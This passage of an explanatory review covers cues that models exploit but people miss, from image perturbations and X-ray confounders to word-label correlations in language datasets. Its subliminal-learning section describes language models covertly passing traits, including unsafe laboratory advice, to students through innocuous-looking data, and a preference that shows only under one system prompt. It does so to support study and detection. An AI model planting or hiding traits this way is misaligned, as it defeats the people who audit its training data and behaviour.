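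In one test, both available answers were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". More than half the time, people chose the class the perturbation favoured. In another test, the right answer was available, and perturbations caused more mistakes than the same perturbations did when turned upside down. This makes it unlikely that the perturbations worked only by making the images harder to see.

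Studies of more obviously strange images disagree about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often anticipate a network's answer, even for pictures that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found weak agreement that varied greatly between people and images. This agreement fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as the choice of images and answer options. Some participants were apparently guessing from superficial features such as colour.

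Perturbations can also change how people see an image if they are designed to. *L-WISE* (2024) describes earlier work that made people see an object as belonging to a different category. It uses small perturbations to make the correct category easier to recognise, in order to help people learn to classify images of, for example, moths and skin lesions.

The best evidence on very small changes comes from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). People compared two versions of the same photo for as long as they liked. For example, they might see two versions of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and be asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of only 2 brightness levels out of 255, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, where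 chance is 50%. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

The human effect was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger perturbations. Even at 16 levels, people rarely made mistakes when asked what a single image showed. The perturbations are therefore not completely invisible, but 52% accuracy is of little practical use to someone trying to detect a cue. If every judgement were an independent guess with that accuracy, a majority vote would need about 1,700 judgements to be right 95% of the time.

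## Texture, blur and scanner traces

People pay little attention to some image cues that, unlike tiny perturbations, are easy to see or to measure with ordinary software. Texture is the usual example.

### A cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape, as people mostly do. The researchers used a program to repaint a photo of one object, such as a cat, with the texture of another, such as elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these images, covering 16 categories. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, classified the images. So did people, who saw each one for 0.3 seconds and then clicked one of 16 icons. The researchers told the participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

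Geirhos and colleagues counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. This excluded a substantial share of the answers, because many of the images were hard for both people and networks. Among the counted answers, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time. Those of ResNet-50, a standard network, matched the texture 77.9% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 57.1% to 82.8%. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant".

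A network can classify many ImageNet photos correctly without using large shapes. One that could only combine information from patches 9 pixels wide had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of photos, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photo in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on these photos chose the shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. As with HANS, the network could learn the intended cue, here shape, once someone had suspected that it relied on texture and had broken the link between texture and label.

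### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test was biased. The repainting covers the background as well as the object, so texture fills more of the image. It also copies colours and small contours along with the texture. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. More fundamentally, the cue a network follows when two conflict may not be the one it needs most in an ordinary photo.

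One study weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. Cutting each photo into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the overall shape. A 6×6 grid also disrupted local shapes, such as the outline of an ear. A filter that smooths fine detail but preserves most edges weakened texture, and turning the photo grey removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photos. Each person saw only one version of any given photo, and the answer buttons had words instead of icons.

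The table gives accuracy on the altered photos as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

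The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on images shuffled in a 6×6 grid. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely heavily on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training greatly reduces the reliance on local shape, although some of the improvement may come from training on photos with similar alterations.

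The comparison between shape and texture is not quite fair, because the alterations differed in strength. By the researchers' measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter would probably have lowered the networks' accuracy further. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which may confuse a network. Even so, the poor results on shuffled photos are hard to explain if the networks relied mainly on texture.

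The two studies also define "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues use the word for any region with similar statistics throughout, even if it contains small shapes, so a photo full of bottles counts as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with older networks depending on small-scale detail much more than people do.

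Texture mattered more in remote sensing, where networks classify land from aerial or satellite images. Smoothing the images substantially reduced accuracy on all five datasets that Burgert and colleagues tested, perhaps because fields and residential areas look like repeated patterns. Networks that classify medical images tended to depend more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which are greyscale.

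Texture is a doubtful example of a cue that ordinary photo classifiers rely on, and an even weaker example of one that human adversaries cannot attack. People can see an elephant's wrinkled skin, and Geirhos and colleagues had little trouble building images to test whether classifiers rely on it. The skin also isn't clearly a spurious cue, and neither is the fine detail of a cat's whiskers.

### Race in X-rays

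Medical images provide better examples, because experts study them closely and still overlook cues that networks can use. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White) from chest X-rays. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient from a group higher than a random patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Across the three groups, one type of network scored 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the X-ray collection used for training, and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from other collections.

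Gichoya and colleagues report that radiologists widely believe people can hardly ever do this. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that radiologists perform at chance. But Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadDiff* that radiologists do not train for the task. It is therefore unclear how much they could learn.

Age, sex, disease and build did not account for the result, since a model that combined them reached an AUC of only 0.65. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. The networks still did well when Gichoya and colleagues clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays to remove information about bone density. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole.

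Gichoya and colleagues also degraded the images. One filter kept only the fine detail, and the networks still performed well even when the radiologists could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. Noise and blur reduced performance more, with AUC falling to between 0.74 and 0.80 for noise and between 0.64 and 0.72 for blur. The networks still beat chance on images of 4×4 pixels.

One result suggests that disease may play a larger part than the diagnoses alone indicate. A network trained on data with the same distribution of diseases in each racial group had an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually makes it smaller, though, which could also explain some of the drop. The researchers could not isolate any image feature responsible for the predictions.

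Later work has identified some possible parts of the cue. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each image to the share of pixels at each grey level, which removed all its structure. A model using only those shares predicted self-reported race with an AUC of 0.77. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the settings used to take and process the X-rays affect race predictions, partly because of biases in how the original datasets were created.

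Shen and colleagues used an automated system to describe how X-rays that a classifier confidently labelled "White" differed from those it labelled "Asian". The system mostly found differences in medical devices, such as where a tube ended, and in how often the lungs looked normal. These differences are only candidate cues, because Shen and colleagues did not test whether changing the devices changed the classifier's answer. In a separate test with known differences between sets of X-rays, the system's first suggestion was right only 47% of the time.

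*An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks predicting race from cardiac magnetic resonance images mainly used regions outside the heart. Cropping the images tightly around the heart reduced accuracy almost to chance. These results show that the cue lies mainly outside the heart, but they don't establish exactly what it is.

A network that can learn to predict race may not use race when it is trained to diagnose disease. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) investigated this in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. They trained networks to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, froze them, and then trained a small add-on to predict race from their internal features. The add-on's AUC was only 0.64 on the original collection and 0.62 on another. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the second figure to 0.59 with almost no loss of diagnostic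 performance, but made no difference on the original collection.

Sutariya and Petersen also review earlier evidence that diagnostic networks encode race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photos. They conclude that diagnostic networks used race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all. Gichoya and colleagues had thought such networks appear to use race, because the networks make different kinds of errors for different racial groups. But according to Sutariya and Petersen, those differences tend to disappear after adjusting for age, sex and disease. The race experiments are therefore strong evidence that X-rays contain a cue experts miss, but much weaker evidence that diagnostic models depend on it.

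### Scanners and broken hips

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence of a diagnostic shortcut. The researchers collected 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture, along with details about the patient and how the hospital handled the scan. Their model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The same image features predicted the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the scan as a priority (AUC 0.79).

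Hospital details alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, better than the X-rays did. Presumably staff treat patients differently when they suspect a fracture, and some of those differences leave traces in the image.

To see whether the model depended on these traces, Badgeley and colleagues built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were similar in other ways. Matching for age and sex left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.76. Matching for patient details such as recent falls and pain as well lowered it to 0.67. When they also matched for hospital details, including the scanner, the AUC fell to 0.52, indistinguishable from guessing.

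The experiment does not show how much the scanner contributed on its own, because the last step matched several hospital details at once. The model may also have been too crude to detect many fractures directly, since it used features from a network trained on everyday photos. A stronger hip-fracture model from another group scored 0.99 on both random and matched patients, although Badgeley and colleagues had fewer details to match in that case. So a model trained on hospital data need not depend on these cues.

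### Beer, beans and knees

A team at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, chose a task with no plausible medical basis. They trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. ZME Science reports accuracies of 73% for beer and 63% for beans. Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many patients avoided each, since always guessing the more common answer might also score well. However, Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers as saying that the results were not "mere chance".

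The networks probably succeeded by recognising where each X-ray came from. ZME Science reports that they identified the clinical site with 98.2% accuracy, and mentions label placement and blacked-out patient details as possible clues. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), a separate study of the same collection, also identified the site with over 95% accuracy and found that patients differed significantly between sites. If beer drinking also varies by site, a network can use the site to predict who drinks beer without learning anything about knees.

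But the site is probably not the only cue. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that attempts to remove such cues were only marginally successful. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, said that when they prevented a network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored.

### What a better-informed adversary could attack

People notice some of these cues but think they are irrelevant. Hospital staff know which scanner they are using, and anyone can see a label in the corner of an X-ray. The adversary only needs a reason to suspect that the model uses the cue, so a hint should be enough, as it was in Go. Varying the cue takes more work, because doctors should not X-ray a patient again just to test a model. But an adversary could search old records for X-rays of fractures taken on a scanner where fractures are rare. The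 right answer is no harder to judge, since the scanner does not affect whether the bone is broken.

Other cues are measurable, but people do not notice them. Examples are the share of pixels at each grey level and a slight blur, which experimenters have planted to see whether people could detect it. For these cues, the adversary needs software as well as a hint. They could adjust the brightness of the X-rays so that the grey levels no longer differ between groups, then ask a radiologist to check that the images still support the same diagnosis. This would remove one cue, but the knee study suggests that a network trained on the adjusted images may use others.

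An adversary cannot directly target a cue that nobody has identified. Covering parts of the image may reveal roughly where the cue is. *Mask of Truth* found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays this way, but accuracy on masked eye photos gave no sign of one in glaucoma detection. The paper warns that a shortcut can still be hidden there, because a model may use the wrong feature within the right region.

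An adversary who cannot identify a cue may still be able to target what it stands for. Badgeley and colleagues chose patients so that the scanner no longer predicted fractures. To do this, they only had to suspect that the scanner mattered, not know how its traces appear in the pixels. Someone could likewise test a diagnostic model on patients chosen so that race and disease are unrelated, without knowing how the model might recognise race.

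Matching needs a lot of data because close matches are scarce. Badgeley and colleagues started with 5,970 test images and had only 411 left after matching for everything. Matching can also only account for details that someone has recorded. The stronger hip-fracture model's score stayed at 0.99, which is good evidence that it did not depend on the matched details, but it could still have used traces of something missing from the hospital's records.

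## Cues in text that readers do not notice

People can see any change to a character in a text, even though they can miss a small change to a pixel in an image. They can also see whether a sentence contains a particular word. But they cannot see from that sentence how often the word occurs with each label across thousands of others, and a model can learn from those frequencies.

### Should any single word predict the answer?

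In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) make the strong assumption that if a task requires understanding language, no single word should reveal anything about the answer. In a task with three labels, for example, each label should be correct for a third of the inputs that contain any given word. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

They argue that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" usually goes with praise in a film review, but the reviewer may be sarcastic or may be denying that the film was amazing, so a competent reader would not judge the review by that word alone. A model that is more likely to predict "positive" whenever the word appears has learned something about how people tend to write reviews. On this view, every link between a single word and a label is spurious, even one that looks sensible.

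In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects to treating all words that correlate with a label alike. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Of the two words, only "amazing" helps make the review positive.

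Eisenstein also shows how rarely real text could meet the condition. Take reviews that consist of a subject, a verb and an adjective. For neither the verb nor the adjective to predict the verdict, positive reviewers must write "wasn't disappointing" exactly as often as "was delicious", and negative reviewers must be just as even-handed. Nobody writes like that, so almost every word will predict a label to some extent. (In the perfectly balanced case the verb and the adjective still settle the verdict between them, so a word can matter without predicting anything on its own.)

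Negation words can mislead a model even though it needs them. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes a word's probability of necessity from its probability of sufficiency. The first is the chance that changing the word would change the label. The second is the chance that adding the word to an input with a different label would produce the label associated with the word. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. "Not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a good model has to use it and goes wrong only when it ignores the rest of the sentence.

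Counterexamples can be hard to interpret because a writer who keeps "not" but wants a different answer has to change something else, and that change may be what causes the model's error. Joshi and colleagues found a similar problem with shared words. RoBERTa-large, trained on MultiNLI, correctly labeled 56.2% of the HANS pairs in which shared words suggested the wrong label, but 93.6% of comparable pairs from MultiNLI. The HANS pairs also use constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive.

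Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add the practical objection that balancing a dataset too little leaves spurious cues in it, while balancing it too much removes meaning that a model ought to learn. They also observe that more powerful models exploit ever smaller correlations.

These objections seem right, since "amazing" does help make a review positive. But many other words are linked to a label more by writers' habits than by meaning, and Gardner and colleagues' test is a good way to find candidates.

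### A link too weak to notice

The test compares how often a word goes with a label with how often it would if the two were unrelated:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that are in examples with the label, and p₀ is the expected share. Suppose a word occurs 900 times in a dataset with three equally common labels, and 351 of those occurrences (39%) are in examples labeled "neutral", compared with the expected 300. The denominator is 0.0157, so z = 0.0567 / 0.0157 ≈ 3.6. Chance alone would produce a value that high about once in 6,000 tries.

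Readers would not notice this difference, because someone who read 30 of the sentences would find about 12 neutral ones on average, instead of 10, and chance alone typically changes that count by two or three.

SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so a few would reach a z of 3.6 by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore set a much stricter threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. A word that appears with one label 39% of the time would need about 1,700 occurrences to pass. A very large number of SNLI's words still passed. The two with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to", probably because workers often wrote neutral sentences by adding a purpose.

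More data from the same writers will not remove such links. Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who draws examples from an unbiased supply and rejects an example with probability r when a word appears with a label that feels wrong for it. With two labels, the word then appears with the favoured label 1/(2 − r) of the time, or about 56% for r = 0.2. A bigger dataset leaves that share unchanged and makes it easier to distinguish from chance. Hiring more writers helps to cancel out personal habits, but not shared ones.

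Gardner and colleagues tested whether models learn these links by giving them inputs with a single word in one sentence and nothing in the other. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. A small language model trained on SNLI assigned the label 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words. On RTE, a far smaller dataset, the difference for a similar model was 2.2 points.

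One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, and a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence. The high-z words presumably also include some with obvious links to a label, so the experiment does not isolate the links that people would miss.

### More cues than anyone could list

A word such as "to" meets all but one of the four conditions for being within an adversary's reach, because nobody suspects it. An adversary who had seen the z-scores could easily write "A woman is talking to two men", which contains "to" and follows from the sentence about the bamboo seller. Without the scores, the adversary would have to guess, and there are far too many possible cues to try. SNLI's vocabulary alone allows about 392 million pairs of words, before counting longer combinations, word order, punctuation or layout.

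Length is harder to judge by eye than the presence of a word, because whether nine words is long depends on the rest of the dataset.

A reader may be unable to detect a cue formed by a combination of words. Suppose a sentence contains five words that each go with "neutral" 39% of the time, with the other two labels equally likely, and that the words occur independently once the label is fixed. Together they raise the probability of "neutral" to 63%. The thousand faint pixels added up in the same way. To tell whether a sentence has such a cue, a person would have to know the weight of every word and add the weights up. Varying the cue is also difficult, because each replacement word has its own weight. Software can do these calculations, and *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) uses z-scores to filter machine-written examples.

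### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Training data can also change a model in ways that have nothing to do with what the text says. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "teacher" model with some trait writes unrelated text, and a "student" model acquires the trait by training on it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed the original design:

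1. They gave the teacher a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) saying, for example, that it loved cats and thought about them all the time.
2. They asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discarded any answer that contained anything but such numbers and the separators between them.
4. They trained a student, which began as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the cat prompt.
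5. They asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and counted the answers that named the animal.

The share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a teacher that preferred wolves and the most favourable training settings for the model's default prompt. There was no effect for dolphins.

Training on any numbers might shift a model's preferences, so a proper control is a student trained on data from a teacher without the trait. An AI research system designed and ran an experiment with this control, reported in *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The teacher had learned to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, but the student trained only on the teacher's answers that a filter judged safe. The student answered 48.6% of laboratory-safety questions unsafely, compared with 20.3% for the untrained model and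 18.3% for the control student. In a similar experiment with image generators, the teacher preferred bananas and the student trained on pictures without bananas. When asked for its favourite fruit, the student drew a banana 25.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the control.

The controls make it unlikely that training alone caused the change. But answers about laboratory safety have some connection to the trait, and the filter may have missed hints that a careful reader would catch. Lists of numbers are much less likely to contain such hints.

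### Why a shared starting model helps

Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises this theorem and proposes a way to find a hidden trait without knowing what it is.

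A simplified case shows why the subject of the outputs hardly matters. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared start by a small change Δ. Its outputs then differ from the student's by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

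Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on those outputs. So even a list of numbers moves the student towards the teacher if the change affected the numbers. The guarantee does not hold for a student with a different starting point, because its J is different.

Transfer can still happen without the guarantee. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number lists from teachers that differed from the students in various ways. They trained the controls on numbers from models without the trait. The table shows how often a student named the animal with higher probability than every control did, and the median gain in those runs.

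| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

All five kinds of transfer were statistically detectable, so transfer does not require a shared starting model, though sharing one makes the effect far stronger. Most of these models were very small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

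Traits can also pass between models in ways that depend less on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for identical models when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which tests an automatic way to describe hidden traits, reports that carefully selected preference data can also pass a trait to a different model.

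### What the student picks up

The theorem does not explain how a prompt can pass on a trait, because a prompted teacher has the same parameters as the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. The student then learns a similar vector, because adding it helps to predict the teacher's numbers.

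They tested this by removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, which prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding the vector to a teacher with no prompt caused transfer. Undoing the change along the student's learned direction removed more than half of the trait, so the vector accounts for much but not all of the effect. The vector also helps explain why some traits fail to transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested, adding the vector directly never made the model prefer the animal, and none of those preferences passed to a student.

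Some studies locate the signal in the data at "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would write different things. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that filtering out these tokens was usually the best way to weaken the effect, but finding them requires other teachers for comparison.

Tang and colleagues found that number frequencies alone can account for much of the transfer. They recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then replaced every number in an ordinary model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies. The new lists kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so order seems to matter more in those models.

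The training method matters too. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The effect was strongest when that set was of intermediate size, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer under full training in a much smaller model, so LoRA is not necessary.

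A student model may not acquire exactly the trait its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, describe a teacher that preferred emerald and a student whose preference for green grew more than its preference for emerald. Another trait grew more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of their comparisons. Someone who tested only for the teacher's trait could therefore miss much of the change.

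### Signals in training and cues in use

When asked "What is your favorite animal?", the student model answers "wolf" because earlier training on lists of numbers changed its parameters. It is not responding to a hidden pattern in the question, which contains no such list. A human adversary, by contrast, looks for cues in the input.

Subliminal learning shows that reading the training data is not enough to rule out a model learning something unwanted from it. The frequency experiments make it more plausible that a classifier could learn weak correlations between words and labels, since small models evidently adjust to slight differences in how often numbers appear. But these experiments do not show that a classifier's answers depend on such correlations. To show that, an experimenter would have to change the cue in an input without changing the correct answer, and see whether the model's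 answer changes.

Nief and colleagues showed that a model's learned preference can depend on its system prompt. Using a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT", they trained one student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. People can read this cue, but an adversary who tested the student only under the Qwen prompt would see no sign of the preference and would have little reason to try another name.

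*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a less obvious cue. A student model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model that preferred one animal scored them. Training then favoured the higher-scoring lists. The student never received any text from the judge, yet its preferences moved measurably towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 analysed versions of the experiment.

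The judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and changing a single letter could shift the scores. They also responded to the size of numbers. Telling a judge that it hated the animal left most of its size preferences in place, so those preferences seem to come mainly from the animal's name being in the prompt. A reader can see every letter and digit but is unlikely to think of checking them. The cue was also weak, as the choice of animal accounted for only 0.4 to 4% of the judges' total effect. Kim and Choi gave the judges their preferences on purpose, so the experiment shows that a model can respond to such cues but does not measure how often ordinary training produces these responses.

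## What human-written examples do to a cue nobody aimed at

The third step of the argument is that an unnoticed cue stays predictive in the examples people write, because nobody is trying to break its link with the right answer. The best objection is that adversaries can break this link without trying to. They see the model's answers and earn a bonus for its mistakes. If a hidden cue causes those mistakes, they will collect inputs where the cue predicts the wrong answer.

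### How collecting errors can break a hidden cue

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples and two labels, and a hidden cue agrees with the right label in 900 of the examples. If a model has learned to answer from the cue alone, the cue disagrees with the label in every example that fools it. After researchers add 800 such examples written by people, the cue agrees with the label in 900 of 1,800 examples, or 50%, and no longer helps predict the label. The writers may have believed all along that their clever wording was fooling the model.

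Retraining the model along the way also stops the fall in agreement between the cue and the answer at 50%. At that level the cue doesn't help predict the answer, so a model trained on the data is no more likely to make errors when the cue is wrong than when it is right. If the writers kept attacking the old model, 1,800 fooling examples would bring agreement down to 32%, and the cue would help predict the opposite answer.

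Agreement may not have to fall as far as 50% before a model ignores the cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where it does not. They attached an irrelevant formatting instruction to the factual questions. When they later added the same instruction to maths problems, the model's search rate on those problems rose from 1.7% to 23.4%. When only 80% of the training examples with the instruction were factual questions, the rate rose from 1.8% to 13.5%, and at 70% it did not rise.

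If 70% were low enough in general, 286 fooling examples would be enough instead of the 800. But Yang and colleagues varied the agreement for only one cue, with one training run at each level, and other models may stop relying on a shortcut more gradually. In the simple linear classifier that Alavi (2026) analyses in *Peel, Don't Whack*, a cue that agrees with the label a share ρ of the time has an influence of log(ρ / (1 − ρ)). This is 2.20 at 90% and 0.85 at 70%, and reaches zero only at 50%.

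The effect is also weaker when the model relies only partly on the cue. Suppose the cue agrees with the label in 900 of 1,000 attempts, and the model gets 10% of those wrong and half of the other 100. That makes 90 errors where the cue agrees with the label and 50 where it doesn't, so the cue still agrees in 64% of the errors. Adding errors like these can bring a training set's agreement down towards 64% but no further. As retraining weakens the shortcut, the two error rates move closer together, and selection has less effect.

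### Attempts that never vary the cue

Selection can only keep examples that people write. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on subtle facial expressions of the people questioning him. He could not answer when he could not see a face. A sceptic could have asked him harder questions without removing this cue, because the sceptic's own face would have kept supplying it.

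Suppose a hidden cue disagrees with the right answer in 2% of a writer's attempts. In ten attempts, the limit in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, the chance of at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. At the 2% rate, 800 fooling examples would take about 40,000 attempts. If the cue never disagrees with the right answer, more attempts won't help. The fine detail of a cat's whiskers, which is entangled with the visible whiskers, may be such a cue.

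Training on the failed attempts, as Nie and colleagues did, can make the problem worse. In 980 of 1,000 attempts at the 2% rate, the cue agrees with the label. Adding all 1,000 to the original 1,000 examples raises agreement from 90% to 94%, while adding only the 20 that fooled the model lowers it to 88%. The failed attempts may be useful for other reasons, but they teach the model that the cue is reliable.

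Writers can also spend their effort on a visible cue. Suppose that reversing a visible cue, such as negation, fools the model half the time. The hidden cue still disagrees with the label in 2% of attempts and fools the model whenever it does. Writers now need only about two tries per error, but the hidden cue disagrees with the label in just 39 of every 1,000 errors. Adding those 1,000 errors raises the hidden cue's agreement with the label from 90% to 93%, even though the round of data collection would look successful to everyone involved.

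### Retraining on a model's own errors

Researchers have tested selection without any human writers. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) briefly trained a first model in the ordinary way and listed the training examples it got wrong. They then trained a second model on the same data with those examples repeated many times. Neither model was trained with labels showing which training examples contained a spurious cue.

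They used four datasets with known cues, including MultiNLI with its negation words. They scored each model by its accuracy on the group of examples where it did worst, typically one where the cue misleads. This score rose by 16.2 percentage points on average, closing 75% of the gap to a method that does use cue labels for every training example. Overall accuracy fell by 4.2 points. This is good evidence that selecting errors can weaken a cue.

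However, this isn't quite evidence that the cue can remain unknown. The method requires choosing how long to train the first model and how often to repeat the examples it got wrong, among other things. Liu and colleagues made these choices using a small set of examples labelled for the cue, and found that these labels were essential.

Alavi tried the method on photos of cats and dogs with four planted cues, such as a coloured tint and a border. Each cue agreed with the label in 95% of the training photos. All four mislead together in only about one photo in 160,000, so the training set of 8,000 would normally contain no such photo for the method to repeat. The method scored 0.2% on its worst group. When a program instead randomised all four cues in the training photos, the score was 70.9%.

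The method can also reduce a model's reliance on one cue while increasing its reliance on another. On photos of cars with two known cues, it removed the accuracy loss from misleading backgrounds but increased the loss from misleading nearby objects to 16.4 points.

### What happens after the visible cues are gone

Alavi's analysis helps to explain this trade-off. In the linear classifier, the part of the input that determines the answer and each of the cues have some weight. The classifier is right if that part plus the cues that agree with the label outweigh the cues that disagree.

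Suppose the real evidence has weight 3, a visible cue has weight 2 and a hidden cue has weight 4. When only the hidden cue misleads, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and the classifier is right. If new training data make the visible cue uninformative and reduce its weight to zero, the hidden cue keeps its weight. Without the visible cue to offset it, the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1 and the classifier gets the same input wrong.

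The same thing happened in real networks. Alavi planted eight cues in the cat and dog photos and randomised four of them during training. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on photos where only some of the other four cues were misleading. The effect was milder in a pretrained network that classified photos of birds. Randomising the background reduced its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photos where only a watermark was misleading. Randomising was still worthwhile overall, because it raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. In the linear model, breaking another cue never makes the worst group worse.

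When human adversaries break the visible cues, they leave the hidden one intact and can make it more harmful. But inputs that reverse only the hidden cue now fool the model, whereas before they would have failed and the writer would have moved on. Writers may therefore become more likely to break a hidden cue by accident in later rounds, provided that their inputs sometimes vary it.

### Twenty rounds of attacks

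Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, collected examples over 20 rounds, compared with three for Adversarial NLI. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages and two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed". One group of workers wrote sentences without seeing a model. A second group tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

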